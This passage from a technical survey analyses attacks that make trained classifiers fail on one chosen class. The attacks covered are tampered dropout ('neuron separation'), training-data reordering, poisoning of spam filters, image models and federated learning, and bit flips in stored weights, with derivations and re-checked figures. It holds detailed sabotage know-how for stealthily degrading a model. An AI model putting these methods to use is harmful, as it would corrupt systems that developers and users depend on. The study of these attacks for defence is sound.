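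Accuracy on high-earning women is the recall of the "high income" class among women, so a ratio that favours low earners amounts to a limited recall attack. It is probably less thorough than sample dropping, because the network still trains on all the high earners and the attacker relies on later batches to undo some of what it learned from them. Ganesh and colleagues tested only two-class tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would suppress one class among many.

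In *Let the Neurons Die* (September 2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues tried to disable neurons by reordering the training data. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their weighted sum is negative. A unit whose sum is negative for every example stops learning. The attack picks images that push the weights of one layer as low as possible and puts them first. With 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images in chosen positions, accuracy after five epochs was 95.0%, compared with 95.9% for clean training. Placing 20, 50 or 75 images lowered accuracy by 0.5, 0.3 or 0.7 points, respectively. The drop doesn't grow steadily with the number of images, and each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for part of it.

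Li and colleagues did much more damage by adding images. They generated 200 synthetic images, labeled them all as the same digit and shuffled them into the training data. They did this for each of the ten digits, using two image-generation methods. Of the 20 resulting models, 17 finished with roughly 86% to 88% accuracy, compared with about 96% for the clean model.

The missing eight to ten points are about what a model would lose if it stopped recognising one digit, since each digit makes up between 8.9% and 11.4% of the test set. One model stayed at 86% to 87% for four epochs and then jumped to about 94% or 95% in the fifth, as it might if it had suddenly learned a missing digit. But another model was about 14 points behind after the first epoch, more than the loss of any single digit could explain. A precision attack could also cause the same overall loss, if the model gave the added label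 to images of many other digits. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, from one run per condition, so their results don't show whether any of these models lost a class.

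## Training a few neurons to push towards or away from a class

Neuron separation, another of the dropout attacks that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, can either lower the target class's recall or make the model apply the target's label to other images. Sample dropping can do only the first, because it hides the class. Neuron separation sets aside a small group of neurons, usually 10% of a layer near the output, and trains them only on a few chosen examples. These come from the target class in a precision attack and from every other class in a recall attack. Dropout stops after training, so the separated neurons take part in every prediction and push it towards or away from the target.

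### How the attacked dropout treats each image

Sample dropping blanks whole rows of the dropout layer's input grid, one per image. Neuron separation mostly blanks columns, one per neuron. In a precision attack, the tampered dropout does the following:

1. For nearly every image, including nearly all images of the target class, it switches off the separated neurons.
2. For a handful of target images, it switches off the other 90% of the neurons and leaves the separated ones on.
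3. It switches off more neurons at random until it has reached the developer's dropout rate.

At a dropout rate of 50%, the ordinary neurons need random dropout of only 44.4%, because the separated neurons already account for a fifth of the zeros. The ordinary neurons therefore train almost normally. They are also trained on nearly all of the target class's images, so the model learns to recognise the class.

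The separated neurons are off for the rest of training, so later images don't correct what they learned from the few chosen images. The ordinary neurons can't learn to compensate for the push either, because it is absent whenever they train and first appears when someone evaluates the model.

By default, each target image has a 0.01% chance of reaching the separated neurons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a 0.05% chance on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network trains on 4,500 planes in each of 12 epochs, so the separated neurons receive 5.4 planes on average. On CIFAR-100, they receive an average of 4.5 apples. Yuan and colleagues give a figure of around six for both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but the same calculation gives only 2.7 for MNIST, which trained for five epochs. Because these numbers are so small, the actual count varies a lot between runs. On CIFAR-10, the neurons would receive two planes or fewer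 in about one run in ten, and nine or more in another one in ten.

### Where the push comes from

Yuan and colleagues describe the resulting bias only in words. The derivation below follows from the softmax formula and is not taken from their paper. It applies where the dropout layer feeds directly into the output layer, as in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

Let hⱼ be the output of neuron j, and wₖⱼ the weight that connects it to class k. The logit of class k is the sum of wₖⱼhⱼ over all the neurons, plus a bias. The gradient of the loss with respect to one of these weights is

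∂L/∂wₖⱼ = (pₖ − yₖ)hⱼ,

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, use the same expression with the opposite sign. Plain gradient descent moves the weight against the gradient, by the learning rate η times its size. For the target class t, this means:

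- an example of the target raises wₜⱼ by η(1 − pₜ)hⱼ;
- an example of any other class lowers wₜⱼ by ηpₜhⱼ.

The neurons are ReLUs, so hⱼ is never negative and these directions are the same for every image.

An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the upward step is proportional to 0.9 and the downward step to 0.1. If the classes are the same size, there are nine downward steps for every upward one. These roughly cancel for an ordinary neuron, but a separated neuron gets steps in only one direction.

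The downward step also shrinks as the model learns to give the target a low probability on images of other classes. At a probability of 0.01, the step is a tenth of its original size. The upward step probably shrinks less. The ordinary neurons are off while a chosen target image passes through the network, so the network has to classify the image using the separated group, which has had almost no training. Its probability for the target therefore stays near 0.1 until that group has learned something. By this arithmetic, a precision attack needs far fewer examples than a recall attack.

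The effect on a new image x depends on how strongly it activates the same neurons. If the group S has trained on target images x₁ to xₙ, the target's logit on x rises by roughly

η Σᵢ (1 − pₜ(xᵢ)) Σⱼ∈S hⱼ(xᵢ)hⱼ(x).

This leaves out dropout's constant multiplier and treats the neurons' outputs as fixed. No term in the sum is negative, so the group never lowers the target's logit. The push resembles the constant b that shifts a class's threshold, but it is stronger for images that produce target-like outputs in these neurons.

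### How the Adam optimizer changes the arithmetic

The models in the 2023 experiments were trained with Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) instead of plain gradient descent. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second, so multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves the steps unchanged.

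This removes much of the precision attack's advantage, because a long series of downward gradients proportional to 0.1 can produce steps about as large as a series of upward ones proportional to 0.9. The downward steps still get somewhat smaller as the gradient shrinks, because the average of the squares covers roughly the last thousand steps, and a gradient that is small compared with recent ones gives a small step.

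Adam may also explain why so few images are enough. Kingma and Ba show that the upper limit on a step is highest for a weight whose gradient was zero at every earlier step. The separated neurons' output weights meet this condition when the first chosen image arrives. With Adam's default settings, the limit is about 3.2 times the nominal step size. The weight keeps moving over the next few dozen batches while the running average of its gradient fades. Those movements add up to about 32 nominal steps if the image arrives after Adam's start-up corrections have worn off.

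The nominal step size for MNIST and CIFAR-10 was 0.001, so a single image could move a weight by about 0.03. If 50 separated neurons each output 1, the target's logit would rise by 1.6, and every other logit would fall by about as much, because Adam scales those steps up too. Together, these changes would multiply the odds of the target against any other class by about 24. The figure depends on the layer's real width and outputs, but a handful of images can plausibly produce a large push.

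Kunstner and colleagues found evidence of the same effect in a more ordinary setting, training a small GPT-2 language model. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on both rare and common words. Five or six images among more than half a million presentations are much rarer than those rare words. Yuan and colleagues trained all their models with Adam, so neuron separation may need many more examples in a network trained with plain gradient descent.

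### Similar masks with harmless aims

Other researchers have trained chosen neurons on chosen data for benign reasons, and their results support the idea that a few neurons can hold the influence of particular examples. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) keeps some neurons on for all the data and ties a few more to each training example, so that dropout leaves those on whenever that example comes up. One in ten training labels was wrong. Turning off the tied neurons cut the share of wrong labels that the CIFAR-10 model reproduced from 99.3% to 3.1%, and raised its accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%. On MNIST, test accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

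*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies the idea to language models trained on some stories many times. A normally trained model memorised the repeated stories almost perfectly. In a model with dedicated neurons, switching those neurons off raised the loss on the repeated stories to about two thirds of its level in a model that had not memorised them.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, came closest to training a push towards a chosen output. They controlled which weights each example could update by blocking gradients, not by switching neurons off. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they confined the updates for the word "California" to one dimension of the model's internal activations. Adding a number to that dimension after training steered the model towards writing about California. The dimension also became associated with the related words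 "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", even though their updates had not been confined to it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same masks as neuron separation. Data on an unwanted subject update only a dedicated set of parameters, and data labelled as harmless pass through the network with that set switched off. In one test, the unwanted subject was Spanish, and the set contained 64 of the 2,048 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each block of a small bilingual model. An attacker leaves the dedicated parameters on after training, whereas Shilov and colleagues set them to zero, which removes most of the unwanted knowledge.

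Unlike neuron separation, this method passes the unwanted data through the whole network and restricts only which parameters that data updates. The dedicated parameters therefore learn alongside the rest of the model. Separated neurons learn to classify the chosen images on their own, which probably makes their push towards or away from a class cruder.

### What happened to precision

The targets were again zeros, planes and apples. The clean figures are averages over five runs, while each attacked figure comes from the one run out of five that lost the least overall accuracy.

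| Dataset | Target precision, clean | Target precision, attacked | Target recall, clean | Target recall, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 97.4% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 65.1% | 84.5% | 95.0% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.7% | 47.1% | 80.2% | 98.0% | 60.9% | 61.2% |

On CIFAR-100, more than half of the images that the attacked model classified as apples were something else, and overall accuracy was slightly above the clean average. On CIFAR-10, about a third of the images classified as planes were not planes, and overall accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The attack barely worked on MNIST. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to MNIST being an easier task, but the separated neurons were probably also trained on only half as many target images as in the CIFAR-10 attack.

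### More images, more neurons and different epochs

In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues raised the chance that a target image reaches the separated neurons from 0.01% to 100%, averaging five runs per setting. Both precision and overall accuracy fell, but precision collapsed at lower probabilities, so an attacker can look for a setting that ruins precision with little loss of accuracy. The researchers suggest staying below 0.1%, which corresponds to about 54 plane images reaching those neurons during CIFAR-10 training. Above 10%, or some 5,400 images, the attack damages the whole model.

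The extreme setting of 100% harms the model because the ordinary neurons train on no examples of the target class, planes, and the separated neurons train only on planes. The model then depends on the separated neurons to recognise planes, but they were never trained to distinguish planes from anything else.

The size of the group also matters. With the chance held at 0.01%, Yuan and colleagues tried separating 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the neurons. Precision fell clearly when they separated 10% or more. At 20%, overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped below 80%, a loss of nearly three points or more, and they advise a stealthy attacker to separate a smaller share. The derivation predicts this pattern because the push is a sum over the separated neurons, and that sum grows with the size of the group.

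To check that so few images could be responsible, they also ran a version without randomness. They picked ten images of planes and showed them to the separated neurons during only one of the 12 epochs. When that epoch came before the sixth, precision fell by about 20 points, about as much as in the standard attack. The drop was smaller when they used a later epoch.

Their explanation, that Adam's learning rate falls towards the end of training, is doubtful for these neurons. As Kingma and Ba explain, Adam's steps tend to shrink near a good solution. This happens because a weight's successive gradients begin to cancel out, but the separated neurons have had no earlier gradients. Another possibility is that the ordinary neurons distinguish the classes more sharply late in training, so a push of the same size changes fewer predictions. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation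 is right.

### Pushing away from a class

A recall attack trains the separated neurons on a few examples of every class except the target. Each example lowers the target's logit, while the other classes' logits go up on their own examples and down on the rest. After training, these neurons push every image away from the target, so only images that the ordinary neurons classify as the target with confidence still get its label.

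At the same setting, the recall attack gives the group nine times as many images as the precision attack. Each image of the nine other classes in CIFAR-10 has a 0.01% chance of being used, which comes to about 49 images over the whole of training, still a tiny fraction of the data.

Yuan and colleagues report that the attack can reduce a class's recall by 50% on CIFAR-10 with only a small change in overall accuracy. The class's precision rose. The effect was weaker on MNIST.

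The drop in accuracy can't have been very small, though. If "50%" means that recall halved from 84.5%, the model lost about 420 correctly labelled planes, or 4.2 points of accuracy. The clean model had mislabelled about 154 other images as planes. Even if the attacked model labelled all of those correctly, its accuracy would still fall by 2.7 points. If "50%" instead means that recall fell by 50 percentage points, the loss would be between 3.5 and 5 points. The loss could be smaller only if the attacked model also corrected other mistakes on the other classes. A developer might overlook a loss of three points, but it is about twice the loss from the precision attack in the table.

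### Attacking without labels

Yuan and colleagues designed a "blind" version of the attack for someone who has only slipped a tampered dropout component into a library and so can't see the labels. The values entering the last dropout layer already separate the classes fairly well, since the layer after it has to distinguish them. So the tampered component groups the images in a batch by the similarity of these values and waits for a group of at least ten. It then trains the separated neurons on the first ten, once. It has to finish within one batch because it can't determine whether groups in different batches belong to the same class.

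The attacker can't choose the target, which seriously limits anyone with a particular class in mind. Yuan and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. The attacker could obtain one labelled image and wait for the group that contains it, or use another model to guess the labels.

They ran the blind version 12 times on CIFAR-10, once for each epoch. The most common class in the group lost between 3 and 47 points of precision in 11 of the runs. The attack had little effect when the group was mixed. In the first epoch, for example, only four of the ten images were frogs, and the precision of frogs fell by 4.4 points. In the tenth epoch, all ten were trucks, and the precision of trucks fell from 88.4% to 41.8%.

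The ninth epoch was the exception, because the attempted precision attack on deer became a mild recall attack. Most of the group were deer and the rest were horses, and the model became biased towards horses. Recall for deer dropped from 68.1% to 54.7%, while precision rose slightly.

The blind attack is also hard to control. In eight of the 12 runs, overall accuracy fell by between 3.6 and 9.4 points. In the other four, it fell by less than two points, but precision fell by only 8.5 points at most. Late attacks were often the strongest, the reverse of the ten-plane test. Each blind run was a single trial on whatever class came up, so the difference may come from purer groups, easier classes or chance.

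### Which images the model relabelled

A precision attack reduces overall accuracy least when its new false positives are images that the model already misclassified. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images of each class, so the published figures are enough to estimate what share of the false positives added by neuron separation are such images.

The clean model correctly labelled 845 planes. Its precision was 84.6%, so it must also have labelled about 154 other images as planes. The attacked model correctly labelled 950 planes, but at a precision of 65.1%, it must also have labelled about 509 other images as planes. The attack therefore added about 355 false positives.

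Overall accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.3%, or from 8,280 correct answers to 8,130. Excluding planes, correct answers fell from 7,435 to 7,180, a drop of 255. If the attacked model labelled all 255 of those images as planes, about 72% of the new false positives had been classified correctly before the attack, and the other 100 or so had already been misclassified.

The clean model gave 1,411 non-plane images the wrong non-plane label, about four times as many as the attack needed. If all the new false positives had come from these images, overall accuracy would have risen by about one point, because the model correctly identified 105 more planes.

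The same calculation works for the label-free runs. The table includes the six that lowered precision by more than 20 points.

| CIFAR-10 run | Target precision | Overall accuracy after the attack | New false positives | Correct answers lost on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes, with labels | 84.6% → 65.1% | 81.3% | 355 | 255 |
| Planes, blind, epoch 4 | 84.6% → 58.0% | 78.7% | 533 | 514 |
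| Ships, blind, epoch 6 | 88.3% → 58.2% | 77.7% | 583 | 594 |
| Horses, blind, epoch 7 | 88.1% → 55.7% | 78.0% | 655 | 596 |
| Frogs, blind, epoch 8 | 84.0% → 45.2% | 75.2% | 1,018 | 851 |
| Trucks, blind, epoch 10 | 88.4% → 41.8% | 73.4% | 1,262 | 1,036 |
| Cars, blind, epoch 11 | 92.0% → 59.1% | 77.1% | 604 | 641 |

In the largest attacks, on frogs and trucks, over 80% of the new false positives had apparently been classified correctly before. About 84% of the available images were classified correctly before the attack, so these attacks were no better than a random draw at picking images that were already misclassified. The labelled attack on planes did somewhat better than random, as expected from a gentler push that mostly affects doubtful cases. No run came close to using up the existing errors before it turned correct predictions into new ones.

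These estimates are rough because they compare separately trained models, and accuracy varies between training runs. A difference of one percentage point is 100 images, which would change the estimate for planes a lot and the estimate for trucks much less. For ships and cars, the loss on other classes is larger than the number of new false positives, so the attacked model must have made some unrelated mistakes. The labelled run was the most accurate of five, so the average attack on planes probably removed more than 255 correct answers.

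On CIFAR-100, accuracy varies too much between runs to show whether the model had classified the false apples correctly before the attack. The attack added about 92 false apples and led the model to identify 18 more real ones. Overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.7 points if all the false apples had been correct before, and risen by 0.2 if none had. Both changes are smaller than the one-point gap between the best clean run and the clean average. With a hundred classes, the attacker can therefore ruin one class's precision without a noticeable loss of overall accuracy, whichever images the model relabels.

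### Whether one measure can move alone

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the precision attack raised the target class's recall by 10.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.8 points on CIFAR-100, and the recall attack raised its precision. These results don't support their claim that this kind of attack undermines only the precision or only the recall of a class and leaves the class's other measures and the other classes unaffected. Shifting a threshold also raises one measure while lowering the other, and the separated neurons work much like a shifted threshold.

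On CIFAR-10, the other classes lost 255 correct answers, which lowered their average recall by 2.8 points, from 82.6% to 79.8%. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because the classifier classified more planes correctly.

The weaker claim that only one of the target's two measures gets worse does hold. This could help the attacker, because a developer who checks how many apples the model finds would see recall rise from 80.2% to 98.0% and might think the model had improved.

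The claim that overall accuracy stays the same depends on comparing the best attacked run with the average clean one. On CIFAR-100, the best attacked run reached 61.2%, which was 0.3 points above the clean average but 0.7 points below the best clean run. Yuan and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that an attacker can train several times and keep the best result. A dishonest cloud provider could do that if it was willing to pay for the extra training. Someone who has tampered with a library usually has to accept the result of the victim's single run, so the average attacked run would better indicate what accuracy to expect in that case.

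## Poisoning the training data to inflate or suppress a class

An attacker who can't modify the training program may still be able to add examples to the training data or change their labels. Researchers call this data poisoning. Spam filters were an early target because they learn from mail that anyone can send.

### Teaching a spam filter to distrust ordinary words

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) distinguishes poison meant to get spam delivered, which is a recall attack on spam, from poison meant to make the filter block legitimate mail, which is a precision attack. For the precision attack, it cites a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to spam. The filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

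*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that did far more damage with the same idea. The target was SpamBayes, a popular filter, which the paper assumes an organisation regularly retrains on incoming mail. The attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers, and each attack message enters the training data correctly labelled as spam.

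SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Before some smoothing, the score is

P(w) = s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and h is the same share for legitimate messages. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. If 101 attack messages all contain the word, its score rises to 0.91. A word found in 100 legitimate messages would rise only to 0.50, so the attack does most harm to the rarer words.

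The attacker doesn't have to choose which words to include, because a single message can hold a whole dictionary. In one test, 101 attack messages, each containing 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups, made up 1% of the training data and caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Half of the test mail was spam. If the filter had labelled all the misclassified mail as spam and still caught all the real spam, its precision would have been about 74% and its accuracy would have fallen by about 18 points. The true loss of precision was probably smaller, because SpamBayes can also label a message "unsure", which Nelson and colleagues regard as nearly as bad for the user. The 1% figure also understates the size of the attack, since attack mail making up 2% of the messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the rest of the training mail.

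A narrower version, the focused attack, blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid. Nelson and colleagues sent 300 attack messages to a filter trained on 5,000. The filter changed the target message's label in 60% of cases even when the attacker could guess only 30% of its words. The attack hardly affects the spam class's overall precision.

Getting spam delivered by the same route is much harder. Graham-Cumming flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. This increased the amount of spam in the training data, so every genuine spam word appeared in a smaller share of the spam and got a lower score. After 341,700 such messages, recall had fallen from 99.80% to about 97%, which let through 101 of 3,417 spam messages. The two experiments used different filters and different mail, but the gap between their results is large because mail that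 enters the training data as spam mostly makes the filter classify more mail as spam. Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker who could get mail labelled as legitimate could mount stronger attacks that deliver spam.

### Drawing every image towards one class

*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, released in 2020 and published in 2022) applies both aims to image classifiers. The supplanter attack aims to make the model give every input the label of one class, the supplanter. The victim attack aims to make it misclassify one class, the victim, while still classifying the others correctly. The owner retrains an already trained network on new data, some of which the attacker has poisoned and labelled.

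| Attack | The attacker chooses the poison to maximise | Retraining minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Supplanter | Σ L(F(x), y) | Σ L(F(x), yₛ) |
| Victim | Σ L(F(x), yᵥ) | Σ L(F(x), y₋ᵥ) |

L is the loss, F(x) is the model's prediction for image x, and y is the true label. The labels of the supplanter, victim and non-victim classes are yₛ, yᵥ and y₋ᵥ. The attacker's sums run over held-out images, and the retraining sums run over the clean and poisoned training images.

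Solving either problem exactly would require the attacker to work out how each change to the poison alters the retrained weights, which is too difficult for a deep network. Zhao and Lao use a shortcut that involves only two logits. To make "deer" the supplanter, for example, the attacker does the following:

1. Take an image of another class, such as a frog.
2. Change the pixels to raise the frog logit f_o and lower the deer logit fₛ, using x_new = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ(λfₛ − f_o)). Here ε sets the size of the change and λ sets the relative weight of the two logits.
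3. Repeat this, and stop if the deer logit rises or the frog logit falls.
4. Label the result "deer".

The network now sees the image as more frog-like than a real frog, but the image is labeled "deer". Zhao and Lao expect that fitting it will force the network to extend the region it assigns to deer as far as possible. The gradient formula from the previous section suggests why this might work. The image's push on the deer logit is proportional to one minus the probability of "deer", so it stays strong until the network gives "deer" a high probability. This takes longer when the gap between the frog and deer logits is wider at the start.

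Two rates measure the attacks' effects. The change-to-target rate (CTT) is the increase in the share of other classes' images that the model labels as the supplanter. The change-from-target rate (CFT) is the fall in a class's recall, written ΔR in the cost formulas. The published CFT formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make a drop in recall negative, but the results count it as positive.

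On CIFAR-10, one crafted image raised the error rate from 20% to about 70% and the CTT from 10% to about 60%. Because the CTT starts at 10%, it is probably the share of all images that the classifier labels "deer". If so, the precision of that label was at most about 17% after the attack, since only a tenth of the images are deer. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 74.87% to 6.73%, with a CTT of 85.60%. The supplanter's precision was then at most about 0.12%, barely above the 0.1% it would have if the classifier gave every image that label.

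These results come from retraining the network on the poisoned image alone, for up to 20 epochs, so they don't show that one poisoned image among thousands of clean ones would have the same effect. Crafting the image did matter, though, because an ordinary mislabeled image raised the CIFAR-10 error by only about eight points, even after 50 epochs.

In a more realistic test, the owner retrained on 1,000 images. With 100 of them poisoned, error rose from about 19% to 36%, and the model labelled 31% of the test images as planes, the supplanter in that test. The model had therefore newly labelled about 21% of the test images as planes, while its accuracy fell by about 17 points. It must have classified at least four fifths of the new false positives correctly before the attack, so this attack, like the larger neuron separation attacks, made little use of existing errors.

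### Breaking one class and sparing the rest

For the victim attack, Zhao and Lao poison the same number of images from every class. They alter the victim class's images as in the supplanter attack and give them a wrong label. They alter the other images to look more like their own classes and leave the labels correct. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the victim class was "truck", the wrong label was "airplane", and 500 of the 1,000 retraining images were poisoned. Only about 50 of those were trucks, so about 5% of the retraining labels were wrong.

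They compared this with two forms of label flipping, which changes the labels but not the images. The last column below is an estimate made by averaging the recall changes over the ten classes.

| Attack on trucks | Fall in truck recall | Largest fall in another class's recall | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of all poisoned images | 18.42 points | 32.65 points (deer) | about 15 points |
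| Flip only the truck labels | 8.01 points | 2.67 points (dogs) | about 0.3 points |
| Crafted images | 51.14 points | 5.27 points (deer) | about 5.5 points |

The crafted attack lowered overall accuracy by close to the 5.1 points that the lost truck recall would cause by itself, so it largely spared the other classes. However, it needed a lot of poisoned images. Truck recall fell by only 7.9 points with 10% of the images poisoned, and by 28.6 points with 30% poisoned.

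The advantage of crafted images over simple label flipping also depends heavily on the learning rate, which is very low in the table. At ten times that rate, flipping only the truck labels lowered truck recall by 41.3 points, and the crafted images lowered it by 65.9. Neither attack did much damage to other classes. An attacker who expects the owner to retrain at the higher rate could get most of the effect by flipping labels alone.

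On ImageNet, adding 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones lowered the victim class's recall by 62 points, although it was harder to avoid harming the other classes. The share of poisoned images was much smaller than on CIFAR-10. It may have been enough because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random set of 1,000 clean images would contain only about one from the victim class.

An earlier attack aimed at one class also damaged the others. In *Selective Poisoning Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Kwon, Yoon and Park (2019) altered 2,500 training images of a chosen class until the network no longer recognised them, then trained on these together with the original data. Accuracy on the chosen class fell to 43.2% on MNIST, 41.7% on Fashion-MNIST (a similar collection of clothing images) and 55.3% on CIFAR-10. They state that the other classes kept their accuracy, but overall accuracy on CIFAR-10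 fell from 91.2% to 80.9%. The chosen class accounts for only about 3.6 of those 10.3 points, so average recall on the other nine classes must have fallen to about 84%. If the altered images kept their original label, the network may have learned to attach that label to other classes' features, which would make this partly a precision attack.

### Why clean examples get in the way

Poisoning takes much more effort than sample dropping and achieves only half the reduction in a class's recall, because a poisoner usually has to leave the class's clean examples in the training data. Sample dropping removes those examples, and it reduced recall to zero without altering any images.

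The gradient formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the network can't tell the n_c correctly labelled trucks from the n_p poisoned ones, and gives them all the same probability p of being trucks. Each clean truck pushes the truck logit up in proportion to 1 − p, and each poisoned one pushes it down in proportion to p. The pushes balance when

p = n_c / (n_c + n_p).

To make another label more likely than "truck", the attacker therefore has to mislabel more than half of the trucks. With sample dropping, both n_c and p are zero. In the CIFAR-10 test, the retraining data contained about 50 clean and 50 poisoned trucks, so p would be about 0.5, and truck recall did fall by about half. The match may be partly coincidence, because the formula describes a model trained to convergence, and retraining at a low learning rate may stop well before then.

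The network in that test had also been trained to recognize trucks before the attack. Zhao and Lao considered retraining it on every class except trucks, the nearest equivalent to sample dropping, but judged that this would take far more data and training. Yuan and colleagues trained their models from scratch under attack, so those models had no earlier training on the target class.

A suppression attack that must protect the other classes needs poison images from all of them, because poison drawn from a single class tends to disturb the rest. The supplanter attack doesn't need to protect them, since any image that moves to the supplanter counts as a success. The published comparison is therefore a little unfair to suppression. A precision attack that had to keep overall accuracy high would also need to limit the damage to other classes, but Zhao and Lao did not test one.

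### How many labels the attacker has to flip

Only some experiments fit the rule that the attacker must mislabel more than half of the class. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) relabelled images of circles as donuts. The attack had little effect unless it relabelled most of the 1,381 circles in the training data.

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, by contrast, the 48 relabelled trucks were only about 26% of the trucks in the training data, yet the model called nearly all test trucks cars. This result should be treated with caution because flipping 96 or 192 labels had the same effect, and 192 is more than the roughly 182 training trucks that the paper counts. One possible explanation is that the clean model already misclassified most trucks as something other than cars. The label flipping achieved little as a precision attack on cars because trucks are so rare. Even if every misclassified truck was a new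 false positive, the precision of "car" fell by at most about three points.

### Poisoning by participants in shared training

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the updated weights to a central server, which averages them. Nobody else sees the data, so a malicious participant can flip labels freely. *AntiFLipper* (2025) notes that the resulting updates can be normal in size, so a server that only limits unusually large updates may miss them.

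In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) simulated federated learning with 50 participants, five of whom trained in each of 200 rounds. In one CIFAR-10 test, the malicious participants labelled all their dog images as cats.

| Malicious participants | Fall in dog recall |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.2 points |
| 10% | 7.9 points |
| 20% | 25.4 points |
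| 30% | 49.5 points |
| 40% | 69.2 points (to zero) |

Recall fell to zero when about 40% of the dogs were mislabelled, although the balance formula would still give "dog" a probability of 0.6 at that point. The poison may be stronger than the formula implies because a malicious participant's own data contains no correctly labelled dogs to counteract it. The similarity of dogs and cats may also have helped, though similarity alone is a poor guide to which classes are easy to attack. In four of six settings, the most effective CIFAR-10 attack labelled planes as birds, a pair that the clean model rarely confused.

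This attack lowered overall accuracy unusually little for its effect on the target class. Losing 69.2 points of recall in a tenth of the images should lower accuracy by 6.9 points, but it fell by only 3.9, from 78.3% to 74.4%. The three-point difference is the term c/N in the recall formula, and probably comes from cats that the model no longer called dogs. In a set of runs with 10% malicious participants, dog recall fell by 6.1 points while cat recall rose by 3.0, and the other eight classes hardly changed. When Yuan and colleagues suppressed the plane class in a CIFAR-10 model, gains in other classes offset almost none of the lost accuracy.

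The same flips are also a precision attack on cats. The clean model already labelled about 200 dogs as cats. If the poisoned model also labelled all 692 newly missed dogs as cats, the precision of "cat" could not have been above 53%, even with perfect recall. The attacker could therefore have severely reduced both the recall of "dog" and the precision of "cat" with the same 3.9-point drop in accuracy. Tolpegin and colleagues did not report precision, so this is only an estimate.

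The attack's timing matters because honest participants keep correcting its effects. When the malicious participants stopped after round 75, the final model recovered almost completely. When they started after round 75, final recall on the dog class averaged 57.5% if at least one of them took part in the last round and 73.1% if none did. Neuron separation avoids this kind of correction.

### An experiment that measured both

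Few poisoning studies report both precision and recall for the attacked class. Two recent studies, *Poisoned Acoustics* and *Federated Art Chase*, give the share of the source class that the classifier mislabelled, which reflects recall but not precision. Ramirez, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration*, report both for a program that detects data-stealing apps. They relabelled malicious samples as benign and retrained a decision tree, which classifies by applying a series of simple tests.

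| Poisoning rate | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 25% | 87.7% | 77.5% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 78.2% | 65.4% | 98.6% |
| 100% | 58.0% | 49.5% | 98.9% |

Their text describes a sharp rise in missed malware, which should lower recall, but their table shows precision falling. The two agree if the table treats "benign" as the positive class. In that case, the published figures imply that benign samples made up about 41% of the test data, and that a poisoning rate of 25% lowered the recall of malware from about 99% to 80% while its precision stayed near 99%. When Ramirez and colleagues flipped labels at random in both directions at the same rate, precision and recall both fell to about 78%.

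The one-way attack lowered the precision of "benign" by 21 points and accuracy by 11. An attacker can't limit the loss of accuracy by relabelling existing errors. With only two classes, any malware that the model gets wrong is already labelled "benign", so every new false positive has to be a sample that the model used to classify correctly.

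## Changing stored weights to redirect a class

An attacker who can write to the memory that holds a finished model doesn't need to poison its training. Developers often save space by rounding each weight to an 8-bit whole number between −128 and 127. The smallest possible change to such a weight is one flipped bit, but that can still change its value a lot. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a flip in the output layer that turns 85 into −43. The flipped bit sets the sign and changes the value by 128, half the range.

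Flipping most bits affects accuracy far less. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that in many networks, flipping even 100,000 bits doesn't consistently lower accuracy unless the attacker picks them carefully. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that up to 64 random flips left the median accuracy of most models virtually unchanged. Researchers therefore judge these attacks by how few well-chosen flips they need, as well as how much accuracy is left.

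### Changing one output bias

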